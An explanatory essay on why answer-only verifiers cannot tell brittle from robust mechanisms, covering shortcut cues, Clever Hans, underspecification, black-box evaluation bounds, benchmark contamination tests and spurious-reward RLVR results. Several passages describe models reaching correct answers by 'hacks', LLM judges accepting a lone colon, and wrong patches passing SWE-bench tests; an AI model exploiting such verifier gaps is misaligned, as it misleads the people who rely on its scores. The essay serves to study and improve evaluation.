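# Brittle and robust mechanisms behind correct AI answers: why a verifier cannot tell them apart, and what can

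## What a verifier checks and what it leaves open

A verifier is any procedure that marks an answer right or wrong, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests that a program must pass, or a rule checker that compares two formulas. Developers use verifiers to score AI models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and to train them through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a model receives a reward whenever the verifier accepts its answer. The verifier usually checks only the final answer. A model's mechanism is the process inside it that turns a question into an answer. Very different mechanisms can produce the same correct answers, but only some keep working when the questions change. Anyone who plans to rely on a model needs to know whether its mechanism will keep working, and often can't learn this from a score on one test.

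### Three programs and one answer key

Suppose three programs take a test of 100 multiplication questions, each with two factors between 10 and 99 and four answer options. One question is 37 × 48, with the options 1,736, 1,776, 1,779 and 1,876.

Program A does long multiplication. It works out 37 × 8 = 296 and 37 × 40 = 1,480, adds them, and picks 1,776.

Program B holds a table of the 100 test questions with their answers. It looks up 37 × 48 and returns 1,776 without doing any arithmetic.

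Program C uses only the answer options, not the question. Whoever wrote the test made each wrong option by changing one digit of the right answer, a different digit each time. The right answer is therefore the option with the most common digit in every column. Here all four options start with 1, three have a 7 in the hundreds column, three have a 7 in the tens column, and three end in 6, so C picks 1,776.

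All three get 100 out of 100. Now change the questions. When a program's method yields nothing, assume it guesses among the four options.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New factors, wrong options written the same way | 100 | about 25 | 100 |
| The original factors, wrong options taken at random from other products | 100 | 100 | about 25 |

Testing with new factors reveals that B cannot multiply, but C still gets full marks. With new wrong options, C fails and B still gets full marks, so an examiner who tried only one of these changes would have passed a program that cannot multiply.

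A robust mechanism keeps giving correct answers across a stated range of changes to the questions. A brittle mechanism gives correct answers on the test questions but fails under changes within that range. If the range covers both changes in the table, A is robust and B and C are brittle. B and C also use shortcuts, which reach the correct answer without the ability the question-writer meant to test. C's shortcut depends on a dataset artifact, a pattern that the dataset's creators introduced by accident and that gives away answers.

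A program can also fail by using a valid mathematical trick where it doesn't apply. One trick works for pairs like 43 × 47, where the tens digits match and the units digits add up to ten. You multiply 4 by 5 to get 20, multiply 3 by 7 to get 21, and write the results side by side as 2,021. A program trained on many such pairs might use the trick on 43 × 48 and answer 2,024, when the correct product is 2,064. The program has a memorised template, a solution pattern that it applies because a question looks familiar, whether or not the pattern fits. It would still get full marks on a test where the trick works for every pair. A single answer can also come from a mix of mechanisms. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table and partly by calculation.

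The word "robust" means nothing without a stated range. If B's table covered all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit factors, B would answer every two-digit question correctly, however the examiner wrote the options, and would be as robust as A over that range. B would still fail on three-digit factors. A may fail there too, if its code always adds exactly two rows of partial products because a two-digit factor never needs a third. C would get full marks on three-digit and even ten-digit questions, provided the options still followed the old pattern. To make a usable claim of robustness, one has to state what should stay stable (such as the share of correct answers), what changes, how far it changes, and how large a drop is tolerable.

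"Shortcut" and "brittle" overlap a good deal, and some papers merge them. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a piece of reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passes when a hint or loophole is present but fails when it is removed, which makes every shortcut brittle by definition. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at the role of a step. It calls a correct solution a "hack" if an essential step substitutes something that experts would not accept as exercising the ability in question. A solution is not a hack merely because its method differs from the reference solution. Testing candidate roots of an equation is also allowed if trial is an accepted method and the search covers every candidate.

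One of their cases shows why it helps to distinguish the two words. The model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the search replaced the number-theoretic derivation the problem was meant to elicit. But the same search ought to work on other products of six consecutive primes of about that size, so it is a shortcut that is fairly robust over that range.

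### Two claims that a correct answer may support

The mechanism behind a correct answer doesn't affect whether that answer is right. 37 × 48 is 1,776 whether the model used long multiplication or looked it up in a table, and that is enough for someone who needs only that product. But people may also take a correct answer as evidence that the model will answer similar questions correctly. This is a prediction about questions nobody has checked yet, and whether it holds depends on the mechanism.

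People mostly read benchmark scores to predict what a system can do beyond the benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that users and policymakers care little about a system's result on any particular mathematics benchmark. They want to know whether it can do mathematics, since that decides whether it can file taxes or teach children. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is therefore an inference about capability, although reports usually present it as a direct measurement. They also argue that this inference rests on assumptions evaluators rarely write down.

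The weak assumption is easy to see in one of the models that Jo and Wilson borrow from educational testing. Each question has a slip probability *s*, the chance that a test-taker with the required skills gets it wrong, and a guess probability *g*, the chance that a test-taker without them gets it right, by luck or by a shortcut. A correct answer is evidence of skill only to the extent that *g* is smaller than 1 − *s*. With four options and blind guessing, *g* is 0.25, which is presumably what a test designer assumes. For program C on the original test, *g* is 1, so its full marks give no information about whether it can multiply.

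### Verifier error is a different problem

Verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of them. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, as when a checker that compares strings of characters treats "0.5" as different from "1/2". A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. In one of these studies, on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model doing the same job produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Some language-model judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Unit tests can also accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed.

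Better checkers would reduce all of these errors but would not help with B and C. The answer key in the multiplication test contains no mistakes, so every answer it accepted was correct. Even a perfect check of final answers does not show how they were produced.

What a verifier leaves open depends on what it is meant to check. Gupta and Joshi observe that if a designer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive. That setup is reasonable, but it requires a verifier with access to more than the answer.

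### Clever Hans

The best-known case of correct answers from the wrong mechanism is a horse called Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany at the start of the twentieth century. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. *Clever Hans* (1911) describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioners knew the answer. Pfungst and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total, and Hans got 3 sums out of 31 right. When they repeated each test knowing the total, he got 29 right. In a separate series with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without meaning to when the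 taps reached the right number.

Hans gave correct answers to questioners who knew the answer, so he would have passed a check against an answer key. His mechanism was also robust over a fair range of conditions. It worked for questioners other than his owner and in the stall as well as the courtyard, and it failed only under changes that nobody had thought to make.

Pfungst also recorded how a badly made change to a test can mislead. In an earlier series the blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not decide whether Hans had seen around them. Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as "blind" tests, and by that count Hans got about half of the "blind" tests right.

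### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have an older pair of terms, performance and competence, for the gap between the score and what lies behind it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to machines, describing competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance but still knows the verb. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids the word "know" by defining performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

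A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being well prepared because they panic. The same is true of models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that cannot reply in the format a test requires, yet assigns the higher probability to the right completion.

Beger, Yi and colleagues measured both gaps in one experiment in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. They asked each model for both the rule and the finished grid, and classified the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that occur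 least often, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid.

When the grids were written out as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the puzzles right, against 73% for people who saw them as pictures. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea. For people the figure was about 7%, although roughly a fifth of the human rules could not be classified. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them. Judged by its stated rules, then, o3 did worse than its accuracy suggests with numbers and better with pictures. A stated rule may not be what produced the grid, though the two agreed in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. All the models in the study are now old, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

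An unfamiliar method doesn't show that a model lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general algorithm for addition is competent even if no human would add that way, while a model with a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it cannot handle new cases. B's extended table of 8,100 products is a hard case for this view, because it leaves no new cases within the two-digit range. Whether to call that competence depends largely on how the word is defined. Someone deciding what to use the program for needs to know whether it will get a three-digit question right, which doesn't depend on the definition.

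### Shortcut learning

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which argues that failures researchers had described under separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, are symptoms of one problem. Image classifiers that recognised cows in pastures failed on cows at the beach because they had learned to use the grass. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from some hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

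Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule of caution adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan: do not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. Millière and Rathkopf worry that researchers who readily doubt a model's successes seldom extend the same doubt to its failures. The cautious rule still seems the better default for someone about to rely on a model, as long as whoever proposes a shortcut as the explanation shows that it exists and that it produces the correct answers.

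They illustrated this with a toy experiment, training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels. It did very well on new pictures made in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between position and shape, so it had been relying on position.

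Geirhos and colleagues hold that it is impossible to tell the three rules apart as long as the test pictures come from a fixed distribution, meaning one unchanging source. A distribution shift, a change in that source between testing and use, can separate the rules, but not every shift will. For example, randomising the size of the shapes would have exposed a network that counted pixels but would not have changed this network's score.

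## Why a score on a fixed distribution cannot identify the mechanism

The stars and moons are a toy example, but those three rules get the same score for a reason that follows from what a score is and applies to any model, subject or verifier.

A model's expected score is its average mark on questions drawn from the distribution. For a model f, this is the sum of P(q) × V(q, f(q)) over all questions q, where P(q) is the probability of drawing q, f(q) is the model's answer, and V(q, a) is the verifier's mark on answer a, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If a second model, g, gives the same answer as f to every question the distribution can produce, the verifier receives the same question and answer from both, so it gives them the same mark and their expected scores are equal.

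This argument holds however good the verifier is and however many questions it checks, provided the two models agree on every question the distribution can produce. It also holds if the models answer partly at random, as language models do, so long as both give each answer with the same probability. A verifier that reads the written working has more evidence, because models can give the same answers with different working. But if it checks only answers, the score will be the same even if f and g have different mechanisms and disagree on every question for which P(q) is zero. This was the case for programs A, B and C on the original 100 multiplication questions.

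### Rare disagreements

Real models seldom agree on every question. Suppose f and g give different answers on a share e of the questions. Their expected scores then differ by at most e, because they score the same on all the others. On a particular test, their scores may be identical. f and g give the same answer to a random question with probability 1 − e, and to all of m independent questions with probability (1 − e)^m.

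If e = 0.001, an average of one question in a thousand separates the two models. The chance that a test of 500 questions contains no separating question is 0.999^500, or about 0.61, and in that case the two models get identical marks on every question. An examiner has to draw 1,000 questions on average to find the first one that separates them. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 3,000 questions, and a 99% chance requires about 4,600.

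These figures assume fresh draws. A published benchmark of 500 questions is one sample of 500, so running it on the same two models every month does not increase m.

Including separating questions in the test doesn't show which mechanism a model uses either, because robust models make mistakes too. Suppose a robust model gets a random 1% of questions wrong, and a brittle model does the same but also fails on the one question in a thousand that separates them. Over 3,000 questions, the robust model would make about 30 errors and the brittle one about 33, but chance typically moves either count by five or six. It would take about 40,000 questions for the expected gap to reach two standard deviations, or 40 errors.

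Looking at which questions the model got wrong helps more. Say an examiner suspects program C's trick and finds three questions where the most common digits lead to a wrong option. A robust model with a 1% slip rate would miss all three about once in a million tests, provided those questions are no harder than the rest. If a model does miss all three, the trick is a much better explanation than bad luck. But the examiner can only run this check after guessing what the cue might be.

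### Rare in the test, common in use

A disagreement on one question in a thousand hardly matters unless such questions become more common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers that case. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, then used by a customer who drives through snow on nearly every trip.

Let d be the share of inputs in use that are of this kind, and suppose d = 0.3, a milder case than the snowy region. A brittle model that fails on all of these inputs and no others has a failure rate of 0.1% in testing and 30% in use.

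Srivastava calls an evaluator passive if it only draws questions from the test distribution and observes the outputs. The main result for passive evaluators is a lower bound on how badly they must estimate the failure rate in use. Whatever method they apply, there is a model for which the average error is at least

(dL/4) × (1 − e)^m,

where L is the difference between the model's failure rate on the rare inputs and its failure rate on the others. In the example L is 1.

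The proof needs only two models, a robust one that never fails and a brittle one whose failure rate in use is 0.3. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint, 0.15, is off by at least 0.15. With probability (1 − e)^m, the test contains no separating question, and the evaluator sees the same answers from both models. If a coin toss had decided which model to test, the estimate would then fall on the wrong side half the time. The average error is therefore at least 0.15 × 1/2 × (1 − e)^m = 0.075 × (1 − e)^m, which is the bound. Because this is an average over the two models, the error for at least one of them must be at least as large.

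| Questions drawn | Chance that none separates the models | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 7.3 percentage points |
| 500 | 61% | 4.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.8 percentage points |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.4 percentage points |

In this example, the actual error is larger than the bound. Suppose the evaluator knows that the failure rate in use is either 0 or 30%, and sees no failures in 500 questions. Reporting 0 is right if the model is robust, but the brittle model also passes all 500 questions in 61% of tests, and reporting 0 is then 30 points too low. The best compromise is to report about 11%, which gives an average error of about 11 points for either model.

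Evaluators need far fewer questions if they draw them from the setting where the model will be used. With d = 0.3, nine such questions have a 96% chance of including a separating one, compared with about 3,000 questions from the test distribution. But evaluators often don't know what the future inputs will be.

The bound concerns the worst case. Srivastava constructs the brittle model to match the robust one perfectly except on the rare inputs, and notes that this does not imply that typical trained models behave that way. Experiments would have to show whether ordinary training produces similar pairs.

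### Held-out test sets

Developers usually set aside part of a dataset before training and test the model on that part. This test catches a model that has only memorized its training questions, provided the held-out questions haven't leaked into the training data, but it misses program C because a random split puts the same accidental pattern in both the training and held-out data.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of pictures where cars mostly appear in cities and birds in nature, so either the object or the background is usually enough to choose the correct label. Nothing in the dataset indicates that a model should rely on the object's shape. A developer has to supply that knowledge, and the right choice depends on the task. For traffic signs, it may make sense to prioritise colour over shape.

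Teney and colleagues also produced such ties on purpose. They trained several models with the same architecture on the same data, penalizing any two that responded to the same features of a picture. In one case, three models that answer questions about photographs gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues. One could not tell from held-out accuracy which model would do best on pictures from elsewhere, and Teney and colleagues conclude that this is true in general without further assumptions.

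Sometimes the brittle model scores higher than the robust one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the picture doesn't show. If so, a model has to use the ink to get the best score on that dataset, and a developer who picks the top scorer will pick a model that depends on marks nobody will have made yet when it is used to help with diagnosis. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the developer more certain to pick that model.

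### The same training with a different random seed

Teney and colleagues had to train their models to differ from one another, but D'Amour and colleagues showed that models can differ by chance alone. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways.

The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, an infected person transmits the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 1.3 per day with D = 1 gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with D = 10, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But about 3% of the population is infected at the peak with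 the first pair, and about 40% with the second. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

For neural networks, the researchers trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only small, arbitrary things, usually the random seed, which determines details such as the model's starting weights. They confirmed that the resulting versions had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them all a "stress test" from a different source.

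The largest image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection. The copies were then tested on artificially corrupted versions of the test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
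| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The averages show that all 50 copies were brittle under most of these changes. The right-hand column shows that copies practically tied on ordinary pictures differed by several points on pixelated ones. The ordinary score did not predict which copies would do better. Despite their nearly equal scores on ordinary pictures, two copies disagreed on average about 16% of them, and on 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

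The same thing happened with ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, which varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. In genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that did about equally well on British test subjects. The predictors' rankings on those subjects and on people from other backgrounds had a correlation of only 0.135.

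D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90, so they were close by that measure. In the stress test, the researchers looked for a gender shortcut, such as rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They measured how closely this tendency followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, so identical training had produced models that relied on the shortcut to very different degrees.

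These models and figures are several generations old. Repeating the experiments with a current frontier model would mean training it dozens of times, which hardly anyone could afford. Still, they show that ordinary training can produce rough versions of the matched pairs in Srivastava's proof without anyone trying to build them.

### A machine that looks up every answer

A large enough set of possible questions does rule out one mechanism, storing all the answers. The argument comes from a dispute about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

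In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test. English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

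The machine would give a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, and that the capacity to give sensible replies, however broad, is not enough. For an hour of conversation, the machine would match Aunt Bertha on every question, so the judge could not tell them apart by their answers.

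Block himself raises the objection that such a machine would be too large to build. If 10^15 of the about 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the machine must store 10^1500 recordings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That is a fair answer about definitions, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know how a real machine works, since real machines have limited storage.

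Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that passing the test is still statistical proof that a machine is not of this kind, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist. Memorising every possible conversation takes storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so memorisation is ruled out if we assume that no machine can have that much storage.

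Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a memorizing machine could last in a Turing test. He assumes speech runs at 200 words a minute and carries about five bits a word, or about 17 bits a second. Each further second of conversation multiplies the number of recordings needed by about 100,000. A machine the size of the universe, storing one bit in every cube about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres across, could hold enough recordings for 37 seconds. Allowing for the time a signal needs to cross the machine cuts this to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds. Better storage or more space would hardly change the result. A universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, would add only 0.6 seconds to the 37.

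Some have argued that if a program compact enough to run on a machine of ordinary size does pass, we can explain its success only by supposing that it contains representations of abstract concepts, abilities to learn and reason, and much else that we would expect in a mind. Aaronson (2011) describes this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* and finds it very interesting, but he takes no position on whether such a program would be conscious or would really understand.

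An examiner can use the size argument to rule out a stored table of products without looking inside the model. There are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. A two-terabyte model file that stored only products would hold about 2.4 × 10^11 of them. If the examiner picks a pair at random, the chance that the file contains its product is about three in a billion. A model that reliably multiplies such pairs without multiple-choice options is therefore not looking up whole products.

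The argument works only if the questions are drawn at random from the whole space. If a benchmark has 500 fixed questions about multiplying two ten-digit numbers, a table of 500 entries can answer all of them, even though there are about 8 × 10^19 possible pairs.

### Cues take almost no storage

Program C never stores a product, and its rule fits in a few lines of code. As long as the wrong options follow the old pattern, enlarging the question space does not make C's task harder. The size argument is based on how many answers a model would have to store, but a model that uses a cue can answer any number of questions without storing the answers.

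This gap was visible in the philosophical dispute from the start. Block suggested that a smaller machine might do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. It would combine a modest number of recorded conversations with "a bag of tricks" borrowed from a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. That roughly 200-line program imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. If the user mentioned a father, it could ask what else came to mind about him. It fooled people in short conversations, though rarely for long if they set out to test it. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) stipulates that the table must be exhaustive and must not depend on tricks. This makes the philosophical argument cleaner, but it excludes the combination of stored conversations and tricks, which an examiner of real models has more reason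 to worry about.

A recent definition has the same difficulty. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, separates memorising from knowing by how a system's description grows. A lookup table memorises because it gets longer with every new answer, whereas a multiplication algorithm knows because it has a fixed length and answers an unlimited number of questions correctly. The distinction works for B, whose table has to grow from 8,100 entries to 810,000 to cover all pairs of three-digit factors. But C also has a fixed length and answers an unlimited number of questions correctly, provided they all come with the old kind of options. Choi defines knowing relative to a domain, so one could say that C knows multiple-choice tests written this way, but that would not show whether C can multiply.

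A model can also combine mechanisms, storing the common cases, using cues for many of the rest and calculating when neither works. Drawing questions at random from a very large space limits how much storage can contribute to the score, but it doesn't show how much of the rest comes from cues and how much from calculation.

### When the mechanism does not matter

We can know that some outputs are correct without knowing what mechanism produced them. Suppose an AI system writes a proof of a long-open conjecture, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, accepts it. The theorem is then true whether the system found the proof by insight or by trying one variation after another, because Lean checked the whole argument. That check covers only this theorem, so it doesn't guarantee that the system can prove the next conjecture. An output that is itself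 a rule or a program falls between a single proven statement and a claim about the system's future answers, since an evaluator can run it on new inputs.

The mechanism also doesn't matter if the test distribution matches everything the model will have to do. D'Amour and colleagues describe a held-out score as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source, and the earlier formula gives the size of that guarantee. If a model answers m random questions without an error, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/m of the questions from that source, or one in a thousand when m is 3,000. This bound also holds in deployment if the questions there come from the same source, for B and C as much as for A.

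The guarantee covers an average, so it can hold even when the failures always fall on the same people. D'Amour and colleagues found weak evidence of this (p = 0.03) when they trained ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions and split the ordinary test set by skin type. For one skin type, accuracy varied between versions by more than they would expect from chance, so how well the classifier works for those users may depend on which version the developer picks.

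The match between test and use also has to last. A shop that sells 10 to 99 items at a time, at whole-euro prices from €10 to €99, could use B's table of 8,100 answers to calculate its bills for years, but the table would fail on the first order for 100 items.

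## Testing for memorised answers and templates

Someone judging a set of correct answers can start by checking whether they were in the model's training data. Most benchmarks are on the public internet, and developers train models on much of it. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can give a model something like program B's table. Outside examiners can rarely search the training data, but they can look for signs of contamination in the model's output. The easiest test is to have the model recite the questions. Comparing scores on old and fresh questions takes more work, since someone has to find fresh questions that are equally hard. Editing questions by hand so that a remembered solution stops working takes the most work, but it can also expose memorised templates.

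### Reciting the rest of a question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of benchmark questions and had models continue the text. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing part word for word and how often it contained the right answer.

One question in MATH-500 is how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", with nothing to indicate 2^24. It wrote out the rest of the question exactly and then solved it, getting 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B, given the same words, made up a different question and answered that.

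Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The table gives Qwen's results on these sets and on two American school competitions, the AMC and the AIME.

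| Benchmark | Rest of question reproduced exactly from 60% | Right answer from 60% | Right answer from the whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

The exact reproductions are better evidence of memorisation than the answers. Llama3.1-8B got only 1.6% of MATH-500 right from whole questions, so its 2.4% from partial ones is weak evidence about memory. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison. It got 43.6% right from whole questions and 15.0% from the first 60%, so a model can sometimes reach the right answer from a partial question, perhaps by inferring what is missing or by luck. Qwen's drop to 2% on LiveMathBench is also smaller than it looks, because it got only 7% right there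 from whole questions.

A model is unlikely to reproduce a question exactly by luck if enough of it is missing. When shown 80% of each LiveMathBench question, Qwen and Llama each completed 5% of the questions, presumably because some endings are easy to guess.

However, a model can memorise a question without memorising its answer. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 17 of the 30, but it answered only 4 of the 30 correctly even when given the full problems.

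A high recitation rate is good evidence of contamination, but a model with a low rate may also have seen the questions. Qwen3-14B-Base, a later model, reproduced 43.6% of the MATH-500 endings, but only 7.4% after Alibaba trained it further to act as an assistant. The further training may have made the model less likely to continue a text while leaving what it had memorised intact.

### Higher scores from random rewards

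Contamination may also explain a strange result about RLVR. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of correctness. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Such rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain to a quirk of GRPO, the training method they used. The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. With random rewards, these increases and decreases should cancel out. But GRPO stops adjusting a token once its probability has moved too far, typically outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02,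 which no probability can reach, so GRPO limits only the decreases. Over many updates, the model does more of whatever it already tended to do.

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen tended to write its solutions as computer code without running it. The share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. Wu and colleagues argue that the training mainly brought out memorised answers.

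To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a generator of random arithmetic problems that cannot have been in Qwen's training data. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. The answers have long decimals, so the model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit, subtracting points for the absolute and relative error. For example, if the right answer is 8,586.0004, an answer of 8,586.2 earns about 0.9 out of 1.

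With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. This fits the contamination explanation, but RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in that it contains only arithmetic and its reward gives partial credit. New word problems with right-or-wrong marking would have been a closer comparison.

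Part of the original gain may come from neither memory nor reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard chat format and 72.2% without it. That 21.6-point difference is about as large as the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several such studies. If a developer credits training with improving reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in the prompt.

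Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs, GRPO's upper limit affected at most 0.2% of Qwen's tokens, and switching it off often improved the score. They also report gains from random rewards for QwQ-32B and for a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 training steps before the run collapsed. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this run can't rule contamination out. Their better evidence comes from a smaller Qwen model that may also be contaminated but gained less, suggesting that contamination alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

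Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because most of its answers are correct anyway. This seems to explain why a strong model would lose little, but not why it would gain 11 points. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also worked for a Llama model on two reasoning tasks, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the effect to particular layers of the model.

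The cause is still in dispute, but whatever it is, a developer who sees a benchmark score rise during RLVR can't assume that the model learned anything from the verifier. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a second copy of the model with spurious rewards as a control.

### Reciting a bug fix

Recitation can also reveal contamination in programming benchmarks. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its fix passes unit tests it cannot see. The human fix is public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

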